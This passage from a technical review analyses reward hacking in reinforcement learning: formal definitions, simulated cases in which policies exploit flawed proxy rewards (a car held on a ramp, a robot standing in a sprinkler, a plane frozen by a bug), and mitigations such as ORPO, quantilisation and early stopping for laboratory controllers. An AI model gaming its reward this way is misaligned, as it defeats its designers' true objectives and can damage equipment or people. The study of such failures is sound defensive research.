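If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ.

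In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is harmless as long as their combined value never exceeds a difference in value that the proxy does count.

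That reassuring result depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Under the two-room reward, a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and no other room has a proxy return of 0.5, and a policy that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

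Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, the same condition used in the theorem on model exploitation, then a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). In the triangle, for example, a small step in the direction $(-1, 2)$ from any interior point raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Such a step exists for any two linear functions unless their gradients point in the same direction or one of the functions is constant. As with simulators, considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

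Useful unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. The original theorem stated that any finite set with at least two policies whose occupancy measures differ allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks them in the same order, hackable if it reverses the order, and trivial if it ranks them equally. The same is true of any number of policies on a line, since a linear reward can only increase, decrease or stay constant along it. The correction is minor, and three policies that differ in unrelated ways satisfy the condition.

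Even an unhackable proxy may be of little use. With only the three corners of the triangle as policies and the proxy $0.8x+0.4y$, delivering at once and polishing forever both score 0.8, and waiting scores 0. The proxy reverses no pair, so it is unhackable, but a team that maximised it could end up with a controller that polishes forever and never delivers a beam. Unhackability guarantees that improving the proxy won't reduce the true return below its starting value, which was already zero in this case.

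A hackable proxy can be perfectly good to maximise, and overlooking this is more common than the opposite error. If the true return is $x+y$, the proxy $0.6x+0.8y$ is hackable, since the two are neither trivial nor equivalent, but both have their maximum at (0, 2). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that hackability does not show whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict. It treats excellent policies with a low proxy return, which training would be unlikely to find, the same as terrible policies with a high one. The theorem is best read as ruling out any proof that an imperfect reward for a controller with continuously adjustable behaviour is safe under every possible change of policy. The argument for safety therefore has to be about which policies training will reach.

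### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose rewards. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a quantity that goes up and down with the true objective under that behaviour. For a reference policy, let $m$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the policy visits, and let $\tilde m$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the same for the proxy $\tilde R$. The proxy qualifies as a correlated proxy if

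$$r=E_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

In the beam example, suppose the existing controller delivers with probability 1/4 at each step, polishes with probability 1/16 and otherwise waits. Its true return is 0.4. Over its behaviour, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.79, counting the zero rewards after delivery, so the proxy looks like a good substitute for the true reward. At the turning point (0.6, 0.8), where the true return peaks, the correlation has fallen to 0.19. The proxy is hackable because the policy that maximises it has a true return of 0, below the existing controller's 0.4.

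Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one excludes a reward that is the negative of the true one, which was never a reasonable proxy, and sets a threshold for how bad a result must be. A mediocre controller that still beats the existing one does not meet the definition. The threshold suits laboratories because most machines already have a conventional controller that can serve as the reference.

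Whether a controller counts as hacking the reward depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. If the reference is poor, a controller could damage a machine in some new way and still earn a higher total true reward, so it would not count as hacking. The correlation can also be misleadingly high, because a penalty that never varies under the reference policy does not affect it. The conventional controllers on TCV, for example, did not use the coils in the way that later caused strain, so the true reward would have looked the same in their logs with or without a penalty for strain.

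Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on several simulated tasks. In each of them the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and in each of them training on the proxy alone ended below the reference. The table gives the median true return over five training runs (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
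|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The last column shows that the learning algorithm could do the task, since it beat the reference policy in all four cases when it had the right reward. In the tomato task, the proxy gives a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

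These results confirm that the definition fits known cases of hacking, which is less than showing that it can predict new ones, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose tasks in which earlier researchers had already found the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the idea further by training a policy against a whole set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. (A penalty on departing from the reference policy's occupancy measure is another remedy that follows from the definition.)

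### Nine proxies in four simulated tasks

Most of those tasks come from Pan and colleagues, whose 2022 study was an early attempt to measure how reward hacking changes as a learning system becomes more capable. They used four simulators. One moves cars along highways where a learned policy drives a few of the vehicles, and another models the spread of COVID-19 through a population with data from Austin, Texas. The third is the Atari game Riverraid, and the last simulates the blood glucose of patients with type 1 diabetes. For these they wrote nine proxies, each flawed on purpose in one of the three ways described earlier (misweighting, ontology and scope):

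| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Hard acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost penalised too lightly | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
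| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

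The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up, but the people stuck on the ramp never got to work. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before people could see a reason for them. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy had no term for the political consequences.

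The triangle suggests why the change can be so sudden. If the proxy is $0.6x+by$, the policy that maximises it delivers at once while $b$ is below 0.3 but polishes forever when $b$ is just above, so the optimum's true return drops straight from 1 to 0. This is only an analogy, because Pan and colleagues varied the network, not the reward. A larger network may have been able to represent and find a corner that the smaller ones could not. The study also had only 10 to 23 clearly labelled policies for each of the problems on which Pan and colleagues later tested detection methods, so trying a few more network sizes might show that some of the abrupt changes are steep but gradual.

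Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways, each in a single task. Longer training on Riverraid first raised and then lowered the true reward when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. The table lists that proxy as harmless because larger networks did not make it worse, so the count of five out of nine applies to network size, not to optimisation in general. In the traffic task, they rounded the policy's acceleration commands more finely, and in the epidemic task they tested more of the population for infection. In both cases the proxy reward stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell, so a team that watched only the training reward would not have noticed the problem.

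A positive correlation between proxy and true returns gave little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for a policy from early in training and for the policy with the best proxy return. It was lower for the second policy but usually still clearly positive, even where hacking occurred. Only proxies whose returns correlated very highly with the true returns seemed safe.

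Two of the cases in the table are less clear than they look. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive without shooting, but larger networks also earned more points, so the flaw did no harm. However, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, which was model exploitation unrelated to the chosen flaw.

Whether the glucose result counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient who could afford it would consider that a success. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and used a proxy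 that prioritised the cost of insulin. The resulting policy saved insulin but let glucose go far outside the healthy range, which is a much more convincing case of reward hacking.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same family of tasks to study how to repair rewards. They argue that a reward that produces a very poor policy may need correcting in only a few transitions (steps from one state to the next). This is true of the beam example, where lowering the reward for polishing from 0.8 to anything below 0.3 makes immediate delivery the best policy without changing the other rewards.

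### From highways to laboratory machines

The glucose simulator poses much the same problem as slow temperature or gas-pressure control in a laboratory. Its policy receives noisy sensor readings every five minutes, has access to the last four hours of readings and doses, and sets a continuous quantity that has to stay within a safe range. The traffic task is less similar, but its flaw could easily occur in a laboratory. Stopping one car improved an average over many, and a controller whose reward averages the error over forty beam monitors could likewise let the error grow at one monitor to reduce the average. The average would not show this failure, even if that monitor were at the entrance to the experiment.

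The frequency of hacking in Pan and colleagues' experiments should not be assumed for laboratory control. They set out to write flawed rewards, whereas a plasma team tries to write a good one and usually discards early versions after seeing what they produce. Laboratory machines also have interlocks and hard limits, which remove some corners of the polytope. In the beam example, if a rule allowed only one polishing step per episode, the best policy under the proxy would be to polish once and then deliver. Its true return would be 0.5, which is half the maximum but much better than 0.

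Network size may also matter less in a laboratory. A controller that must respond within 50 microseconds, like the one on TCV, cannot grow by a factor of ten thousand. Laboratories are more likely to increase optimisation by training for longer, running the control loop faster or adding sensors, and Pan and colleagues report only one experiment on each of the corresponding changes. Those experiments are still a reason to retest a controller when it is retrained after an upgrade, even if the reward is unchanged.

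## Limiting how hard a policy pursues its reward

If a designer suspects a flaw in the reward but can't find it, they can still train on that reward and stop short of its maximum. In the beam example, the policy at the turning point had a true return of 0.6, compared with 0 for the policy that maximised the proxy. Several methods aim for a policy like the one at the turning point without measuring the true reward, but the designer has to supply something else instead, such as an angle, a correlation or a reference policy.

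### Stopping at the turn

Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping training early. It compares the proxy return gained in each step of training with the distance that the policy's occupancy measure moves. Training stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1}) - J_P(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_P\rVert$$

Here $J_P$ is the proxy return, $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of the $i$-th policy, and $\lVert R_P\rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector, ignoring the part that potential-based shaping can change. The designer supplies $\theta$, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. While the gain stays above the threshold, the return cannot fall under any true reward within that angle, but it would fall under at least one of them once the gain drops below the threshold.

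In the beam example, the proxy vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and the gain per unit of distance drops from 1 to about 0.45 at the turn. If the bound equals the true angle of 53°, the threshold is its sine, 0.8, so training stops at the turn. Any bound above 27° gives the same result. With a bound of 20°, the threshold is only 0.34, and training continues until the policy polishes forever. Too large a bound can also reduce the true return. If the physicists valued polishing as much as delivering, the true angle would be 8°, but a bound of 30° would still stop training at a true return of 1.4 instead of 2.

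Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their small artificial worlds, and the true return never fell after rising. On average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss is that large because the rule stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle would fall, even if most would keep rising. The team had built both rewards and could compute the angle between them. A laboratory would have to estimate it, perhaps from experts' judgements of sample runs, and an estimate that is too small can remove the protection entirely. It would also have to estimate occupancy measures from many simulated episodes. (Anyone who implements the rule should follow the formula above, because the inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed.)

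### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy and charge the new policy for departing from it. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The chi-squared term is zero if the two policies behave identically. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time in states that the reference seldom visits, and it is infinite if the new policy does something the reference never does.

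Theory suggests the weight $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. The weight comes from a lower bound on the improvement in true return:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left[\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right]$$

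If the bracket is positive, the true return has improved, even though nobody has measured it. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy will make the bracket positive.

The beam example has such a policy. The existing controller has a true return of 0.4, and $r$ is 0.79. On the scale of returns used before, the penalty weight is about 0.35:

| Policy | Proxy return | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Penalised score | True return |
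|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Always polishes | 1.60 | 4.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Delivers at once | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Delivers with probability 0.55, otherwise polishes | 0.89 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The last policy has the highest penalised score. The theorem guarantees it a true return of at least 0.56, and its actual return is 0.71. Delivering at once would be better still, but the penalty rules it out because the existing controller so rarely behaves that way.

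A simpler and more common penalty compares action probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ is $\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. In language-model training, a whole response is in effect one action, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. In a long control task, the two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a reference controller moves a magnet current up or down by one unit with equal probability, 10,000 times. The current usually ends within a hundred units or so of where it began. A policy that moves it up 55% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.005 per decision, yet the current ends about 1,000 units higher. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect with blood glucose, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step let glucose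 drift far outside the healthy range.

They compared the penalties on the four simulated tasks described earlier. The figures are median true returns over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose returns in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
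| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, ORPO achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the epidemic task it achieved only 11%. In the tomato task it outperformed training on the true reward, so training on the true reward does not set a strict upper limit. The penalties on action probabilities did little or nothing to improve results in the epidemic and glucose tasks.

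These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the table uses whichever penalty weight gave the best true return. Choosing that weight requires measuring the true return for every weight, and a team that could do that would have less need for a proxy.

ORPO also trains a second network to tell the new policy's data from the reference's, and converts that network's confidence into an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each state. Most conventional controllers are deterministic, so if one is used as the reference, any voltage other than the one it would send for a given observation has an infinite penalty. To avoid this, a team can add noise to the reference in the simulator, or penalise differences in the states visited but not in the actions. The theorem still holds for states alone if the reward does not depend on the action.

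ORPO appeals to laboratories mainly because it can discourage harms that nobody listed. If the old controller on TCV never drove the coils in the way that caused the strain, a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions would have lowered that strategy's score.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO still trains on one proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is $r$, and looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them. The worst reward has a closed form, which reduces the problem to maximising

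$$r\,z(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - z(\pi)^2}$$

where $z$ is the improvement in proxy return over the reference, in units of $\tilde\sigma$. The subtraction of $z^2$ is the main change from ORPO. Part of any departure from the reference simply follows the proxy, and the correlation already fixes how the true reward responds to that part, so only the remainder needs a penalty. In the beam example the change hardly matters, since both objectives choose a policy with a true return of about 0.71.

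In simulation the robust method had mixed results. Its true returns, from runs whose scale differs from that of the previous table for traffic, were:

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

In the traffic and tomato tasks, robustness reduced ORPO's improvement over the reference by about a quarter. In the epidemic task, ORPO scored below the reference, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. More thorough training of the network that estimates the visit ratios raised ORPO's return to −11.1, so poor estimation probably caused the failure.

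The robust method's advantage is much larger under the worst reward in the set. In the traffic task, its worst-case score was −268, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. However, the method fixes the reference policy's average score at exactly zero for every reward in the set, so keeping the reference would have beaten every policy in the table by this measure. The scores are so extreme because the worst-case reward can assign huge losses to states that the reference hardly ever visits, and they do not predict what would happen on a real machine.

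A variant rules out the strangest rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. Its worst-case scores were 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the epidemic task. Both are positive, so it beat the reference even under the least favourable weights. The variant was less robust to missing features. Both scores turned slightly negative when the evaluation used the features of the true reward, including some that training had left out. In the epidemic task, the missing feature was the political cost of restrictions.

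Choosing $r$ is a serious practical problem. The paper reports results for nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of four tasks. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies beat the reference on true return, including two of nine in the traffic task. The paper selects $r$ by the worst-case score, which at least does not require the true reward. Errors in training seem a likelier cause of the poor results at low $r$ than excessive caution, which is the paper's explanation. A cautious policy should stay near the reference, but with $r=0.1$ the tomato policy had a true return of 0.13, far below the reference's 5.96. If experts can score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, a team can estimate $r$ directly and use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

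### Discounting uncertain rewards

Staying near familiar behaviour is an indirect way of avoiding states where the reward may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tries to identify such states by disagreement. The method trains several estimates of each action's value and also asks several people to rate it. The policy then chooses the action with the highest

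$$\frac{\bar Q(s,a)}{1+\lambda\,\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\bigr)}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the people, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With $\lambda=2$ and the other weights at 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 8 and both disagreements at 2 scores 1.6. An action worth 5 with both disagreements at 0.2 scores 3.6 and wins.

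When estimated values are negative, the formula ranks an uncertain action above a certain one with the same estimate, because dividing −4 by 2, for example, gives −2. The cylinder and cyclotron rewards were always negative. A team would have to shift rewards like these above zero before using the formula, and the shift is harmless only if all episodes have the same length.

On a grid of 100 squares with three deceptive traps, Singha's method visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for the standard algorithm DQN, a reduction of 93.6%. The test favours the method because Singha simulated all the raters and programmed them to disagree about the traps. A test on a smaller grid is more informative. Ordinary Q-learning made about 16 trap visits per episode, and discounting by disagreement among the value estimates alone, without any raters, reduced this to 4.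 Adding disagreement among the raters reduced it to roughly zero. The method still did poorly at the task itself. The average true return on the smaller grid rose from −19.8 to only −4.0, although reaching the goal was worth 10.

The method assumes that larger reward errors come with more disagreement, which is plausible for a reward learned from inconsistent ratings. But as with simulators, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the estimates share, such as a harmful effect that a hand-written formula omits. Human raters would help only if at least one knew about the effect.

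### Quantilisation

Quantilisation is a simpler way to restrain optimisation. A quantiliser ranks the actions that a reference policy might take by their proxy reward, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the reference's own probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with a program that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the reference.)

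The safety bound takes one line to prove. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference, so for any hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$,

$$E_q[c] = \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top } q}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_{\text{ref}}[c]}{q}$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times the reference's. Suppose one in 10,000 of the magnet settings that operators choose would damage a component, and these settings score highest. A program that picks the highest-scoring setting would damage the component every time. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would do so at most once in 1,000 attempts, even if nobody knew which settings were harmful or why.

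How much performance quantilisation gives up depends on how good the reference's better actions are. If the true values of the reference's actions are normally distributed and the proxy ranks them correctly, the best tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With $q=0.01$ the average rises by about half, to 2.67, but the bound on cost rises from ten times the reference's cost to a hundred times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilisation would probably lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of a system's planning and not only the harmful part.

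The bound also weakens quickly if the controller quantilises every command separately, since each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by $1/q$. To keep the total factor at ten over 10,000 steps, $q$ would have to be about 0.99977, which would make the controller practically the same as the reference policy. Quantilisation therefore suits slow, one-off choices much better than fast feedback. Such choices include a magnet setting for the day or a planned current profile for a discharge.

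Choosing $q$ is difficult because the right value depends on the hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to decide on an acceptable risk. Everitt and colleagues, whose random choice among high-reward states was a form of quantilisation, also had to fix the cut-off in advance. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, the method assumes that the teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but not mistakes that the teacher often makes. For example, if operators regularly wear out a part without noticing, ten times that wear may be unacceptable.

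### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty has a weakness that quantilisation and ORPO can help to explain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and study policies that maximise

$$E[U] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies provably have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy and the true value is light-tailed, these policies achieve essentially no more true value than the reference.

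The trick is to behave like the reference almost always and very occasionally do something with an enormous error in its favour. Suppose the reference's chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and a new policy raises this chance to $1/t$. The policy's average reward then rises by about 1.5, however large $t$ is. The penalties behave very differently:

| Threshold $t$ | Chance under reference | Chance under new policy | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
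|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 100 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero because it depends only on the logarithm of how much likelier the rare event has become. If the error had an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 1 at both thresholds, so the penalty would still limit the change. Computing the KL penalty from occupancy measures instead of action probabilities does not fix the problem. A chi-squared penalty works better in this example because it depends on the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In general, raising the average reward by a fixed amount requires at least a certain chi-squared divergence if the reward has finite variance under the reference.

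The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the divergence will grow together. Their proof for sequences of actions also assumes that each action has a predictable result and that the return depends only on the final state, which fits text generation better than a noisy plasma. Their result for light-tailed errors is reassuring. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence, even light-tailed errors can cause trouble if they are concentrated among mediocre outcomes.

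Selecting only outcomes whose measured reward exceeds a high threshold also fails when the errors in that reward are sufficiently heavy-tailed. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes falls back to the average for the reference distribution. A quantiliser with a very small $q$ could therefore take on more risk and gain almost nothing.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two reward models that other researchers had trained to score text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The team also searched for texts with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results don't rule out heavy tails among other texts, since there are far too many possible texts to search.

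Many rewards in scientific control avoid the problem because they have limits, as the TCV and cyclotron rewards do. A reward with an unlimited term, such as the reciprocal of a measured error, would be more vulnerable, especially if a sensor occasionally reads almost zero. But limiting a reward can introduce another flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with capped rewards, which receives the same penalty for a huge loss no matter how large the loss is. Similarly, a capped penalty for damage would be the same for a cracked coil as for a wrecked vessel if both reached the cap.

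### When there is no good reference

KL penalties, ORPO, the robust method and quantilisation all measure safety relative to a reference policy, and some experiments have none. A team trying to produce a plasma shape for the first time has no existing controller to use as the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that KL penalties in language-model training rely on a reference policy that already performs well, and they developed their method of repairing rewards for cases without one. Even an established controller may be a poor reference if it causes slow damage that nobody has measured.

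A good reference can also prevent the discovery that justified using reinforcement learning. On TCV, a strong penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would have discouraged both the strategy that strained the coils and the promising new way of sustaining the plasma current. On the cylinder, a reference that never switches the jets on would rule out any use of them. None of these methods can distinguish harmful new behaviour from useful new behaviour, because both look equally unfamiliar.

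A team can compromise by moving the reference in stages. It trains a policy near the current reference, tests it, and makes it the new reference if it passes. This eventually allows large changes, but the guarantees weaken with each stage. After two rounds of quantilisation with $q=0.1$, the guarantee only limits the expected cost to a hundred times that of the original reference, unless tests between rounds show that the real cost is lower.

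The studies of these methods all used simulations or language models, not real instruments. Existing laboratory controllers do have hard limits on their commands, and many training algorithms restrict how far the policy may move in one update. Restricting updates keeps learning stable, but a long series of small updates can still lead to a reward hack. In Singha's test, TRPO, which restricts updates in this way, visited the traps about 4,360 times, slightly more often than DQN did.

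Quantilisation would probably be the easiest method to try on a real machine. Accelerator operators with a log of several thousand past settings could rank them by the proxy reward and pick one at random from the top tenth. This would need no new training and would only choose settings that the machine had already run.

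## Testing a controller and repairing its reward

Restraining the optimisation limits the harm from an undiscovered flaw, but a team still has to decide whether the finished controller may run on the machine. The team cannot decide this from the training return, because a policy that hacks the reward also earns a high return. It needs held-out measures, which it computes for every candidate policy but never uses as reward. The list of unwanted effects that the reward leaves out is a good source of these measures. For the cylinder with two jets, that list contained the oscillating sideways force and the jets' energy use.

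### Warning signs

The quickest check is how much time each actuator spends at its limit. The policy that found a shortcut on the simulated cylinder kept its jets at their limit, although its training curve looked normal. But saturation does not prove a flaw. In the towing tank, the constant-speed strategy with the least drag ran both small cylinders at full speed, and this was the behavior the team wanted. An engineer who knows the actuator can often tell the two cases apart by considering what a full day at the limit would do to it.

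Reward that keeps rising while the held-out measures stay flat also deserves a closer look. To detect this, a team has to save policies throughout training and evaluate each one on both the reward and the held-out measures. A plateau can be harmless, as on TCV, where a lower shape error in simulation brought no benefit on the tokamak for the easy task. A held-out measure that gets steadily worse is stronger evidence of a problem.

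A reward that merges several scores can hide a drop in one of them. If two scores change from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.75 and 1.0, their product rises from 0.72 to 0.75, so the team should plot every score separately. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a simulated robot that gained 78% in speed and lost 43% in precision. Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on how much precision the job needs, which someone has to work out from the job rather than from the reward.

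### LIGO's two requirements

In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues used physics to work out what a controller should do for the LIGO detector at Livingston. The detector's mirrors hang about 4 km apart from four-stage pendulums. The laser light between them pushes hard enough to make one of their tilting motions unstable, so a feedback controller has to keep them aligned. Below about 3 Hz, it must counteract the shaking of the ground. Between 10 and 30 Hz, where physicists hope to detect heavier black holes merging, the pendulums already block most ground motion, and the angle sensor picks up almost only noise. A controller that reacts to this noise shakes the mirrors and can mask the signal. The problem is hard because stronger control at low frequencies tends to inject more noise at higher ones.

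A tilt error $\Delta\theta$ changes the length of the light's path by $\frac{L}{2}(\Delta\theta)^2$, where $L$ is the distance between the mirrors. The error has three parts: an offset $\theta_o$ of about 250 nanoradians from other alignment systems, a slow part $\theta_s$ from ground motion, and a tiny fast jitter $\theta_f$ in the 10–30 Hz band. When the sum is squared, the terms that matter in that band are the ones that multiply the jitter by something slow:

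$$\Delta L \approx L\,(\theta_o + \theta_s)\,\theta_f$$

The offset is therefore a natural target for the slow error. Once $\theta_s$ is down to 250 nanoradians, eliminating it would only halve the bracket. The team required a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) below 250 nanoradians.

The jitter requirement was for the controller's noise to stay ten times below the quantum back-action limit, which is the disturbance that quantum fluctuations in the laser light cause in the mirrors. Meeting it required at least ten times less noise than the conventional controller produced.

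### Scoring frequencies

These requirements concern frequencies, whereas a reward has to score each moment. Buchli and colleagues bridged the gap with digital filters. Each filter passes one range of frequencies in a signal, and its output at any moment depends on the recent past, so a large output means that the signal has lately contained a lot of that range. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, turns the size $v$ of the output into a score:

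$$s(v) = \frac{1}{1 + 19^{\,(2v-g-b)/(b-g)}}$$

The score is 0.95 at a "good" level $g$ and 0.05 at a "bad" level $b$. The reward is the product of all the scores. The policy that the team ran in December 2024 had four. The levels are in counts, the units of LIGO's control computer, and one count of angle error is about 2.5 nanoradians:

| Signal | Frequencies | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle error | Below 3 Hz | 20 | 300 |
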